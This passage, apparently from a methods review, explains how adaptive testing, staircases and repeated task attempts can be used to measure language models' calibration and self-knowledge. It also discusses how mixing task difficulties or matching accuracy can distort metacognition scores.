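Since a correction can't make up for missing errors, researchers need tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. Psychologists and educational testers have long looked for such tasks, because a person's hearing threshold or a candidate's ability is also easiest to measure with them. Most of their methods require ordering tasks by difficulty. Without such an ordering, researchers can run each task many times and count the successes, which is more direct but takes much more computation.

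### Staircases

In a staircase hearing test, the examiner makes a tone quieter each time the listener hears it and louder each time the listener misses it. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, describes this procedure and several variations. It also works for a language model if the tasks come in ordered levels of difficulty:

1. Start at the level that seems most likely to be the boundary.
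2. Give the model a task. If it passes, move one level harder, and if it fails, move one level easier.
3. Continue until the direction has changed six or eight times.
4. Average the levels at which the direction changed.

This simple rule settles where the model passes half the time, because moves in each direction are then equally likely. To settle at a higher pass rate, researchers can use the "two-down, one-up" rule, whose name comes from hearing tests, where turning the volume down makes the task harder. The tasks get harder only after two passes in a row, and easier after any failure. If P is the pass rate at the current level, the chance of two passes in a row is P². At a 90% pass rate, the next move is towards harder tasks 81% of the time. At a 50% pass rate, it is only 25%. The moves balance when

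P² = 0.5, so P = √0.5 = 0.707

Requiring three passes in a row raises the target to 79%, and requiring four raises it to 84%. Reversing the four-pass rule, so that tasks get easier only after four failures in a row, lowers the target to 16%.

Researchers need tasks on both sides of the boundary to measure a calibration curve. Levitt suggests running two staircases at once, one that settles at 84% and one at 16%, and switching between them at random. These targets are close to 82% and 18%, the best targets for determining a logistic curve's position and slope together. In an experiment where five listeners judged whether a sound came from the left or the right, the staircases at 84% and 16% measured the spread of the curve with about 30% less error variance per 100 trials than a pair at 71% and 29%.

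Step size matters a good deal. Levitt describes a version in which the steps shrink as the test goes on. The test loses about a quarter of its efficiency if the first step is twice the ideal size, and nearly all of it if the first step is half the ideal size. Shrinking steps also did better than fixed ones in the simulations in *Small-sample characterization of stochastic approximation staircases in forced-choice adaptive threshold estimation*, provided that the test started with a clearly easy task and a large step.

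A staircase can also fail if the pass rate doesn't fall steadily as the level rises, which is its one essential assumption. On two-option questions, where guessing gives 50%, the simple rule never settles at a stable level and drifts towards tasks on which the model only guesses. Human listeners may notice the rule and change their answers to suit it, but a language model that gets each task in a new conversation has no record of the earlier ones. Pooling confidence reports from all the levels a staircase visits can also inflate measures of discrimination.

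### Bayesian staircases

A simple staircase chooses each level from the last few results. QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, uses all of them. King-Smith and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, set out its steps:

1. Give each possible position of the boundary a probability, using past experience.
2. Test at the most probable position.
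3. Multiply the probability of each position by the chance of the observed result if the boundary were there.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the probabilities are concentrated in a narrow enough range.

Suppose a model's boundary is equally likely to be at level 3, 5 or 7, and the model passes a task at level 5. The chance of passing would have been 12% with the boundary at level 3, 50% at level 5 and 88% at level 7. Multiplying each chance by the starting probability of one third, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives updated probabilities of 8%, 33% and 59%. QUEST would test next at level 7, the most probable position. A variant called ZEST would test at level 6, the average position weighted by probability. King-Smith and colleagues calculated the results of tests with up to 20 trials and found that ZEST gave more precise estimates than QUEST.

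QUEST assumes that the boundary stays fixed during the test, that trials are independent, and that the curve has the same shape wherever the boundary lies. The best success rate to aim for depends on that shape. For the lopsided curve common in vision research, it is about 78% on yes-or-no tasks and 90% on two-choice tasks. For the logistic curve, the figures are 50% and 81%.

### Tasks with a difficulty setting

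Staircases are easiest to use when researchers can set the difficulty directly, for example by changing the number of digits in a multiplication problem or, as in LifeEval, the size of the allowed error. They can first try a few tasks at widely spaced settings, then generate more where the model has mixed results. They can generate unlimited new tasks, so they never need to score a model on the ones they used to find its boundary. A program can often compute the answers too, which avoids most errors in the answer key.

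The pass rate at one difficulty setting is still an average over different tasks, so researchers who use a staircase that gives each task once can't tell whether the model has about a 50% chance on each task or always passes some and always fails others. The setting can also be too coarse. If a model passes nearly every problem with eight digits and almost none with nine, no number of digits puts it at its boundary, and researchers need to vary something else.

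### Adaptive tests of language models

Most benchmarks have no difficulty setting. Computerized adaptive testing, which comes from educational exams, instead takes the difficulty of each question from the answers of earlier test-takers:

1. Collect the answers of many other models to every question, and fit a response curve to each question.
2. Start with an average estimate of the new model's ability.
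3. Ask the question with the most Fisher information at that estimate, which is usually one the model should pass about half the time.
4. Update the estimate using all the answers so far.
5. Repeat the third and fourth steps until the test reaches a fixed length or the standard error is small enough.

Hofmann and colleagues built a system of this kind, Fluid Benchmarking, and tried it on six language models at many stages of their training. They compared a model's rank on one benchmark with its rank on another that tests the same skill. With 50 questions per benchmark, the two ranks differed by 8.8 places on average, compared with 15.2 when they ranked models by accuracy on 50 random questions. Much of this gain came from fitting response curves, because ability estimates from random questions already reduced the difference to 11.1. With 500 questions, the full system did only slightly better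 than plain accuracy (8.3 against 9.1).

The number of questions needed also changes as a model improves. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test at a fixed precision, one model needed about 20 HellaSwag questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. Their system also avoided faulty questions, which tend to provide little information because their response curves are shallow. Its 100-question tests from MMLU, a broad knowledge benchmark, contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in a random sample. Avoiding mislabelled questions would also help a test of confidence.

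Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted their curves to the answers of more than 3,000 models. Their system, ATLAS, allows for guessing and discards questions that models answer correctly more than 95% of the time. It asks between 30 and 500 questions, picking each at random from the five most informative so that it doesn't depend too heavily on one type. The table shows the results when the test stopped at a standard error of 0.1. The error listed in the table is the average difference from the ability estimate that uses every question.

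| Benchmark | Questions ATLAS used | Error | Error with 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41 | 0.157 | 0.240 |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 0.064 | 0.103 |
| WinoGrande | 70 | 0.155 | 0.167 |

Abilities in this study range from about −3 to 3, so all these errors are fairly small. But if the standard error really were 0.1, the average error would be about 0.08. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande it was nearly twice that, which suggests that the fitted curves overstated the test's precision, so the test stopped too early.

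Balkır and colleagues extended adaptive testing to work that graders score on a scale, such as summaries and translations. They kept the logistic curve for the expected score, μ, and assumed that actual scores have variance k·μ(1 − μ) around it, where k measures scoring noise. The information in one item is then roughly μ(1 − μ)/k, so the most informative items are still those with an expected score of one half.

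The method is designed to rank models, so testing stops once the order of each neighbouring pair is known with 95% confidence, or once the budget runs out. In tests with four new models at a time, it used about 22 items per model, or 2% of the full set. The correlation with the full ranking averaged 0.75 (Kendall's τ), compared with 0.62 for random items on the same budget. Its high-confidence orderings were correct 99% of the time. However, it reported ties for 51% of pairs, while the full data supported ties for only 26%. Running the other models to fit the curves is also expensive, and the savings cover that cost only after about 70 further evaluations on the same data set.

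### Whether adaptive tests can measure confidence

None of these three studies tested the models' confidence. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar work, including an adaptive test of medical knowledge with 38 models, but it also concerns ability. Some of the methods it covers estimate ability from token probabilities instead of single right or wrong answers. These methods can't independently check whether those probabilities are accurate, because they already treat them as evidence of ability.

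*Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* (2026) compares a model's self-assessment on medical questions with the performance implied by the model's ability and each question's difficulty. This gives every question an expected pass rate without repeated attempts. But that rate may be wrong for a particular model. If a question is harder for the model than expected and the model lowers its confidence accordingly, the method would count an accurate self-assessment as an error.

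The usual rule of choosing questions the model should pass about half the time would also need to change, because those questions alone can't reveal the slope of the calibration curve. It would be better to choose some questions with expected pass rates near 20% and others near 80%, but such a test has not yet been shown to work for language models.

### Repeated attempts at terminal tasks

Researchers can avoid response curves by running a model on the same task repeatedly and counting its passes. If the true pass rate is 50%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 16 percentage points after 10 attempts and 9 after 32.

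*Blind Spots*, a study from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, used 32 attempts per task on computer terminal tasks such as configuring systems and repairing code. The researchers compared GLM-5.2, a large model with downloadable weights, with two small ones, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Before any attempt, each model estimated its chance of success five times from the task description alone, and the researchers averaged the estimates. Each attempt then ran in a fresh copy of the environment, and the task's own tests determined whether it passed.

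The table gives the results for two sets of tasks. The average forecasts come from adding the published gap to the success rate.

| Task set | Model | Success rate | Average forecast | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite (100 tasks) | GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | +13 |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | +22 |
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | +38 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | GLM-5.2 | 62% | 77% | +15 |
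| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 32% | 56% | +24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 22% | 63% | +41 |

All three models were overconfident, but their forecasts fell almost as much as their success rates on the harder set. Their sensitivity ratios were between 0.8 and 0.9, whereas o1's was 0.08 between GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the three models' overconfidence therefore looks like a constant bias that could be removed by subtracting a fixed amount from every forecast.

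The forecasts seem to have been much less useful for telling tasks apart within a set. On TBLite, the Brier scores were 0.21 for GLM-5.2, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B. If each model had forecast its own average success rate for every task, the scores would have been 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. Removing a constant bias lowers a Brier score by the square of the average gap between forecast and outcome. That would bring the models' scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, so the forecasts would still have done about as well as a constant. An AUROC would help explain why, because forecasts that rank tasks correctly can still get a poor Brier score if they are too extreme.

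Repeated attempts at a single task can also reveal errors in a model's forecast for that task. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of passing a task that involved token authentication over a websocket, a type of network connection. GLM-5.2 passed 26 times out of 32, or 81%, so its forecast was close. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts, which makes a true pass rate above 9% very unlikely. A single failure would have been much weaker evidence of a bad forecast, since a model that passes 88% of the time still fails about one time in eight. Qwen3.5-9B's forecast was closer on another hard task, where it gave itself an 18% chance and passed once in 32 attempts.

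### Screening for mixed results

*Blind Spots* kept every task whatever the results, so the researchers could fairly compare the forecasts with all 32 attempts. If researchers instead use repeated attempts to select tasks, they need to score confidence on new attempts.

In the earlier pool of 1,000 tasks, 800 have a 95% pass rate, 100 have a 50% pass rate and 100 have a 5% pass rate. A researcher could run each task ten times and keep those the model passes three to seven times. A task with a 50% pass rate has a 912/1,024, or 89%, chance of landing in that range. A task with a 95% or 5% pass rate has a 1.15% chance. On average, the researcher would keep 89 of the tasks with a 50% pass rate, nine of those with a 95% pass rate and one of those with a 5% pass rate. About 90% of the remaining 99 tasks would therefore have a 50% pass rate.

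Looser rules keep different mixes of tasks. The last two columns show the kept tasks' average pass rates, first on the screening attempts and then on new ones.

| Rule for keeping a task | Tasks kept | Truly even-odds | Pass rate while screening | Pass rate on new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed its only attempt | 185 | 50 | 0% | 37% |
| Passed 1 of 2 | 136 | 50 | 50% | 72% |
| Passed 3 to 7 of 10 | 99 | 89 | 52% | 54% |
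| Passed 1 to 9 of 10 | 461 | 100 | 73% | 77% |

A model whose confidence on each task equals its true pass rate would still look overconfident on the screening attempts, for the same reason it would on questions selected because it had failed them. With the one-in-two rule, its average confidence would be 22 points higher than its pass rate on those attempts, but the gap would disappear on new attempts.

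With ten attempts and the stricter rule, the average gap is only two points, but the error is larger among the easy tasks. The nine easy tasks that get through the screen are those the model failed at least three times, so their pass rate during screening is about 69%. The model correctly reports 95% confidence on them, but scoring it against the screening results would make it look 26 points overconfident at that confidence level. Scoring it against new attempts removes this error too.

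Researchers can save many of these attempts by screening in two stages. They first run each task four times and drop those the model always passes or always fails. They then run six more attempts on each remaining task, which reduces the total from 10,000 attempts to about 5,500. The three-to-seven rule then keeps about 90 tasks, of which 81 are even-odds.

A set almost entirely of even-odds tasks suits tests of confidence after an attempt, but not tests of forecasts. The looser rule of one to nine passes is more useful for forecasts because it keeps tasks from all three groups and still yields about 100 failures when the model attempts each task once more.

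### How far a boundary carries over

A task at one model's competence boundary may be too easy or too hard for another. The websocket task was well within GLM-5.2's abilities but seemingly out of reach for Qwen3.5-9B. *Blind Spots* gives a top leaderboard score of 87.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while the strongest small models reach 28.8%. Most of the benchmark's tasks are therefore too hard for small models, while the best systems are close to the maximum score.

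Question difficulties estimated from other models' answers work fairly well for estimating a new model's ability. When Li and colleagues left all Mixtral models out of the calibration data, the average error on ARC, a set of science questions, was 0.091, compared with 0.084 for a random selection of models. For models released after the calibration models, it was 0.126. But Balkır and colleagues found that fixed sets of questions could fail badly with new model families. On TruthfulQA, using the questions that had best separated the known models put three new models in roughly the reverse of their true order. Adaptive selection did much better, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.87 for the two ways of scoring answers.

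A test of confidence is more sensitive than an ability estimate to errors in a task's estimated difficulty, because it compares each forecast with a single task's pass rate. An ability estimate combines dozens of answers, so such errors partly cancel. A sensible compromise is to use other models' results to draw up a shortlist of tasks, then confirm their pass rates with repeated attempts by the model under test.

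Old tasks also become too easy for new models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. Adaptive testing can't choose suitable questions if a benchmark no longer has any. It also works less well for a model stronger than all those used to fit the curves. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no calibration model could answer all get the same maximum difficulty, so the system can't identify which are only slightly too hard for the new model.

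For agents, the boundary also depends on the harness, the program that passes commands and results between the model and the computer. *Blind Spots* compared four harnesses and found that Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on TBLite was 43% with one and 25% with another. GLM-5.2 had its highest success rate, 84%, with the same harness that gave Tmax-9B its lowest, 47%. Screening tasks with one harness may therefore select the wrong ones for a test with another.

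### The cost of long tasks and the rest of the benchmark

Repeated attempts take much longer for agents than for short questions. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied a data-analysis agent that tens of thousands of people use each month. One run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours, so ten runs in a row would take more than a day.

Developers who test an agent regularly may already have the results they need. She and Lin had 574 past runs from 52 days, enough to calculate a pass rate for every question. But past pass rates can be a poor substitute for new attempts. One of their methods skipped questions that had nearly always passed or nearly always failed in the previous week and filled in the usual result. When this left 69% of the questions to run, the estimated score was off by an average of 1.54 percentage points, compared with 0.93 for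 a random sample of 67% of the questions. Part of the error probably came from counting questions with high pass rates as certain passes. Past runs are more useful for finding questions with mixed results than for scoring confidence on them.

With 200 questions, an adaptive test that allows for several kinds of ability was off by 1.03 points, compared with 1.79 for a random sample. She and Lin nevertheless deployed a fixed set of questions spread across the range of difficulty, because it was simpler to run. They found that this set also worked for five other families of agents without new calibration, which suggests that a boundary doesn't have to be located again after every small update if the aim is only to track an overall score.

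She and Lin also warn that the pass rate on adaptively chosen questions may not match the pass rate on the whole benchmark, so they fill in a predicted pass rate for each question the agent didn't attempt. Average confidence has the same problem. In the screening example, easy tasks make up 80% of the pool but only 9% of the tasks that pass the three-to-seven rule, so overconfidence on the selected tasks may be very different from that on the whole pool.

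In theory, a researcher could correct for this by giving more weight to tasks that were unlikely to pass the screen. But each of the nine easy tasks would then stand for 87 others, and the result would depend almost entirely on them. A separate random sample of the pool gives a much steadier estimate of average overconfidence. For forecasts made in advance, researchers can also ask the model about every task in the pool, because a forecast takes very little compute compared with an attempt.

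## What goes wrong when difficulty is mixed or accuracy is matched

A model that succeeds on about half the tasks in a set gives plenty of right and wrong answers to compare. The result can still mislead, because how much the tasks vary in difficulty strongly affects how good the model's self-assessment looks.

*How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) gives an extreme example from vision research. On a two-choice test, half the images have no contrast, so the viewer can only guess and gets 50% of them right. The other half have full contrast, and the viewer gets them all right. Overall accuracy is 75%, the same as on a test where every image has a suitable medium contrast. But on the mixed test, the viewer can simply report low confidence when there is nothing to see and high confidence otherwise.

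This strategy gives high confidence to two-thirds of the right answers and to none of the wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.83. If every image had the same medium contrast, even an ideal observer with 75% accuracy would reach only about 0.71. Nearly everyone would get the same high score on the mixed test, so it would hide real differences between people. A benchmark that mixed single-digit sums with questions about obscure facts would have the same weakness as a test of language models.

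### How much a staircase inflates the scores

Rahnev and Fleming looked for this effect in data from 31 people who had each completed 500 trials, deciding which of two displays contained a patch with higher contrast than the rest. A two-down, one-up staircase had kept accuracy near 71% by adjusting the contrast, so each person saw a range of difficulties. The researchers calculated each person's scores first from the most common contrast level (122 trials on average), and then from all the levels together.

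Combining the difficulty levels left task sensitivity (d′) about the same but raised every measure of metacognition, including the AUROC by 0.034 and the M-ratio by 0.18. The M-ratio corrects for a person's overall d′, but it can't remove the advantage of telling easy trials from hard ones. The larger number of trials didn't explain the increase, which remained when the researchers used the same number of trials with and without combining the levels.

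The increase was larger for people whose staircases had covered a wider range of contrasts, and these people also tended to have lower scores at a single contrast level. A staircase may therefore raise the scores of weak judges most and make people look more alike than they are.

Rahnev and Fleming recommend using one level of difficulty, or scoring each level separately and averaging the scores. This is harder with ordinary benchmarks, where a model can have very different pass rates on questions with the same difficulty rating.

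### The highest score a forecast can reach

Tasks of a single difficulty work well for testing confidence reported after an attempt, but not for testing forecasts. If every task has a 50% pass rate, even a model with perfect self-knowledge can only achieve a forecast AUROC of 0.5, as with the coin flips described earlier.

Even when pass rates vary, perfect self-knowledge may not produce a high AUROC. On the earlier set, with half the tasks at a 30% pass rate and half at 70%, perfect forecasts reach only 0.70. On average, 70% of the model's successes come from the easier tasks, and so do 30% of its failures. If we pick one success and one failure at random, there are three possibilities:

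- The success has the higher forecast, with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
- Both have the same forecast, with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.
- The failure has the higher forecast, with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.49 + 0.21 = 0.70. No forecast based on the task alone can score higher on this set, because the remaining variation is due to chance between attempts at the same task.

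For any set of tasks, the highest expected AUROC for such a forecast is

0.5 + D / (4p̄(1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the average pass rate and D is the average absolute difference between the pass rates of two randomly drawn tasks. All the sets below have 50% accuracy.

| Pass rates in the set | Highest AUROC for a forecast |
|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.50 |
| Half 30%, half 70% | 0.70 |
| Half 20%, half 80% | 0.80 |
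| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.83 |
| The U-shaped distribution that Wang fitted to real tests | 0.91 |
| Half 0%, half 100% | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.68 is therefore close to the highest possible score on the set with pass rates of 30% and 70%, but well below the limit on a typical benchmark. Researchers who run each task many times can estimate this limit and report it beside the score. With only a few attempts per task, luck makes the pass rates look more spread out than they are, so the estimated limit is too high.

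When a model reports its confidence after an attempt, researchers can hold difficulty fixed by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with hidden states, the internal values a model computes as it processes text. Across different questions, features of the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states did. But the hidden states still helped to identify which of two answers to the same question was right. This comparison requires questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

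### Self-knowledge or difficulty that others can see

When pass rates vary, a model can get a good AUROC by recognising which questions are hard for everyone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* points out that lower confidence on questions that seem difficult can make a system more reliable without reflecting any self-knowledge. To test for self-knowledge, researchers need to check whether a model's confidence predicts its own results better than general difficulty does.

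Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models to say yes or no to whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then tested whether they could. Using factor analysis, they placed each question on two scales, one for how confident the models were as a group and one for how well they did. They then removed the questions on which nearly all the models agreed, keeping only those where 10% to 90% of the models said yes and 10% to 90% succeeded.

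The table gives the correlation between the two scales for judgements made before an attempt.

| Benchmark | All questions | Questions on which models differed |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (facts, with the source passages removed) | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.21 | 0.00 |
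| LegalBench (legal reasoning) | 0.04 | −0.03 |

Moran and Whiting's description of this as a collapse fits Omni-MATH and MATH, but a weaker link remained on three other benchmarks. On MATH, the correlation also barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.34, when the models judged, after succeeding with extra help, whether they could have succeeded without it.

Removing the easiest and hardest questions also lowers a correlation automatically, because it narrows the range of both scales. In a simple linear relationship, halving the spread of one scale would reduce a correlation of 0.59 to about 0.34. Some of the decline is therefore not evidence about the models.

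The two scales also describe the models as a group, so even a strong correlation would not show that any model knows its own abilities. Moran and Whiting tested this more directly by comparing models in pairs. If one model says it can answer a question and the other says it can't, the first should do better on that question. The link was very weak, averaging 0.037 on SQuAD on a scale from −1 to 1. It disappeared among models of similar accuracy on every benchmark except MATH. On MATH, they found that reasoning models were often solving the problem before saying whether they could. Such forecasts might still help a user, but they don't show that a model can judge its abilities without first trying the problem.

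Another model's confidence can even predict a model's results better than the model's own confidence does. Moran and Whiting asked individual models for the same judgement 20 times and used the share of yes replies as the model's forecast. In six of seven cases, the average judgement of all the models predicted a model's results better than its own forecast did. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 for the group's average and 0.62 for the model's own forecast.

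This is good evidence that the models' stated judgements contained little knowledge specific to each model. But most of the analysis used a single yes or no per question, which doesn't distinguish 55% confidence from 99%, so a weak model-specific signal could have gone unnoticed.

### Evidence of weak self-knowledge

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests whether models act on their uncertainty, without asking them to state it. In the main test, the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a simulated teammate did on 50 questions. For each new question, it then chooses to answer or to leave the question to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. An earlier test had established which of the questions the model could answer.

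A model could do well at this game by delegating questions that look hard. Ackerman therefore adjusted for visible signs of difficulty, such as subject, question length and, where available, human difficulty ratings. For some models, the adjustment also included the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

After this adjustment, many of the 17 models still tended to keep the questions they had answered correctly before, with correlations of up to 0.3. Ackerman also compared the decisions with how spread out each model's answer probabilities had been in the earlier test, which measures the model's uncertainty whether or not its answer was right. This correlation reached nearly 0.5.

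The visible signs often predicted a model's decisions at least as well as its uncertainty did, and they sometimes misled the models. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers more often, even though they were better than average at them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a team score above both its own accuracy and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

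The two studies have compatible results because the studies adjust for different things. Ackerman adjusted for difficulty that shows in the question, while Moran and Whiting compared each model with other models. A question about a little-known politician may look easy but be hard for every model, because few texts mention the answer. A model that delegates this question may be responding to real uncertainty, but that uncertainty would also predict other models' failures.

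In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of another model that read the same question. On complete question sets, the other model's hidden states usually worked about as well. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a sign that one would succeed was usually a sign that the other would too.

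The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions but none on mathematics. The 5% may overstate how much a model knows about itself. On these questions, the model under test fails whenever the other model succeeds, so the other model's self-knowledge makes its predictions about the model under test worse and widens the gap.

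Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, found a similar difference between what models state and what their probabilities contain. They asked 33 models that process images and text to predict their accuracy on different kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading text. The open models' predictions identified the harder of two kinds only 52% of the time, while the other models' average accuracy identified it 94% of the time.

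The researchers then removed the difficulty shared by all the models to see whether each model's predictions followed its own strengths and weaknesses. The average correlation was 0.12, with a 95% interval that included zero. When the models answered just five questions of each kind, the average probability they assigned to their answers had a higher correlation of 0.26 (0.18 to 0.34). Stated confidence after each answer reached only 0.13. For GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, the correlation was 0.78 for answer probabilities over all the questions and −0.03 for stated predictions, but figures for any single model are imprecise because they are based on 11 kinds of task.

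### What a model learns from its own results

Training can make a model's forecasts much more accurate without teaching it to recognise all its errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict how likely they were to answer a multiple-choice question correctly. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on topics left out of the training data. Some of this improvement may have come from the change in how confidence was measured, because the researchers replaced stated confidence with a number read from the model's hidden states.

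The trained forecasts followed accuracy closely only on questions similar to the training data. On other questions, they were closer to the model's consistency, meaning how strongly it favoured one option over the rest. Yax and colleagues define consistency as

1 − H / ln M

where H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, calculated with natural logarithms, and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. That number is the same whether the favoured option is right, for an accuracy of 97%, or wrong, for an accuracy of 1%.

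On medical questions about new topics, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model forecast a high chance of success on many medical questions it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, where the test problems were much like the training problems, its forecasts correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

Yax and colleagues call the use of consistency first-person metacognition, because it depends on the model's own state and carries over to new subjects. In what they call third-person metacognition, the model learns its record on familiar questions, much as an outside observer could.

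Two test sets with the same accuracy can therefore give very different results for the same model. The forecasts will look good if the model's errors are scattered guesses, because its consistency will be low when it is wrong, but they will look bad if it keeps choosing the same wrong answers. Selecting questions with mixed results over repeated attempts makes this harder to notice, because it removes the questions the model always gets wrong.

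A model's average overconfidence can also fall while it remains poor at predicting which kinds of task it will do worse on. Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their accuracy and tested them on kinds of visual task left out of training. Average overconfidence fell from 13–16 points to less than three. But when asked which of two new kinds of task they would do better on, the models were right only 48% to 68% of the time. Training them on another model's accuracy gave similar results on that question, which suggests that the training had captured little about their own abilities beyond their overall accuracy.

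### Matching accuracy by changing the mix of answers

When two models differ in accuracy, researchers sometimes try to compare their confidence at the same accuracy. Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting the stronger model's answers. If its accuracy is a_A and the weaker model's is a_B, each right answer gets weight a_B/a_A and each wrong answer gets weight (1 − a_B)/(1 − a_A).

Reweighting a model's answers can match its accuracy to another model's, but it can't add information about the model's errors. For example, lowering a model's accuracy from 95% to 60% means counting each right answer 0.63 times and each wrong one eight times. In a test of 200 questions, the model's ten errors would then make up 40% of the total weight.

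Weighting also changes the meaning of calibration. Suppose the stronger model always reports 95% confidence, the weaker one always reports 60%, and both have an ECE of zero on the original test. After weighting, the stronger model still reports 95%, but its weighted accuracy is 60%, so its ECE rises to 0.35, while the weaker model's stays at zero. The stronger model's calibration error comes from the weighting and doesn't appear on any real set of its answers.

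Yang and colleagues also tried two other methods. In one, they kept only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, typically 78% of them. This removes the questions that only one model got right, where Ashuach and colleagues found signs of self-knowledge. In the other, both models judge the same candidate answers. This avoids the problem with weighting, but it partly tests how well models judge answers another model wrote.

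The model with the better ECE kept its lead under all three methods in only 28% of 120 comparisons. This supports Yang and colleagues' warning that raw ECE is a poor way to rank models of different accuracy. However, a reversed ranking doesn't prove that the original winner was worse calibrated, because the matching itself can produce the reversal.

### English and African languages

Grimbly tried several ways to match accuracy, and they led to very different conclusions. The study used AfriMMLU, a set of 500 four-option questions that professionals translated from English into 16 African languages. Seven models averaged 69% accuracy in English and 35% in the African languages. Their token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages.

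The lower score could mean that the models are worse at judging their answers in African languages. It could also mean that the questions are harder for them in those languages, with more lucky guesses that no confidence score could identify. The table shows how the gap changed depending on which English answers were used for comparison. Comparisons that needed a measure of difficulty used the errors of the other models in the study.

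| English answers used | African AUROC minus English AUROC |
|---|---|
| All answers | −0.22 |
| Right answers discarded at random until accuracy matches | −0.22 |
| Only the hardest questions, until accuracy matches | +0.02 |
| Same hard questions in both languages | −0.06 |
| All questions, compared at equal English difficulty | −0.16 |

Comparing all answers shows what users of each language would experience with the same questions. To keep its error rate as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions, starting with those it was most confident about. If its confidence had ranked the same answers perfectly, it could have answered 51%.

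Discarding right answers at random leaves the expected AUROC unchanged, so a smaller share of right answers isn't enough to cause the gap. But random removal also keeps the same proportion of well-founded answers to lucky guesses, so it doesn't show what would happen if the English questions were harder.

Guessing alone could produce a gap of about this size. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among four options, and always knows which it is doing. At 69% accuracy, it knows 59% of the answers, and its AUROC is 0.93. At 35% accuracy, it knows only 13% of the answers, most of its successes are lucky guesses, and its AUROC is 0.69. The AUROC differs by 0.24 even though the model's self-knowledge is perfect in both cases. Real models don't divide questions so neatly, but a gap of 0.22 is not enough to show that their self-knowledge is worse in African languages.

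When only the hardest English questions are kept, so that accuracy is as low as in the African languages, confidence works no better in English. But questions can be hard for different reasons. On the hardest tenth of English questions, a larger group of ten models got only 16% right, less than the 25% expected from guessing, and their AUROC was 0.37. These questions seem to mislead the models into confident errors, whereas an African-language question may be hard simply because the model understands the language poorly. Matching accuracy then compares two different kinds of difficulty. When Grimbly instead used the errors of 5,226 other models to measure difficulty, English AUROC on the hardest tenth was 0.54, so this result depends on how difficulty is measured.

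Comparing the languages at equal English difficulty removes the advantage that English confidence gets by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones. Between 54% and 91% of the original gap remained, depending on the measure of difficulty and the weight given to each of the ten levels.

Questions matched on their difficulty in English can still be harder for a model reading them in Swahili or Wolof. On the easiest four of the ten difficulty levels, accuracy in the African languages was still 46 to 56 points lower than in English. The levels with the largest differences in accuracy also tended to have the largest differences in AUROC. The remaining AUROC gap could therefore come from weaker self-knowledge, harder questions, or both.

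As a more direct test of the effect of language, Grimbly machine-translated the African-language questions back into English for eight of the models. Accuracy rose by nine points and AUROC by 0.06, and at equal English difficulty the gap shrank from 0.18 to 0.14. Reading the question in an African language therefore seems to cause part of the gap. But translation improved accuracy as well as confidence, so the test doesn't separate the two explanations either.

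To separate them, researchers would need questions that a model answers equally well in both languages, at an accuracy well above guessing, without choosing English questions because they are hard. AfriMMLU has few such questions. At the difficulty levels where the two accuracies were within ten points, the models got only 16% to 40% of the English questions right, and in both languages their confidence poorly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

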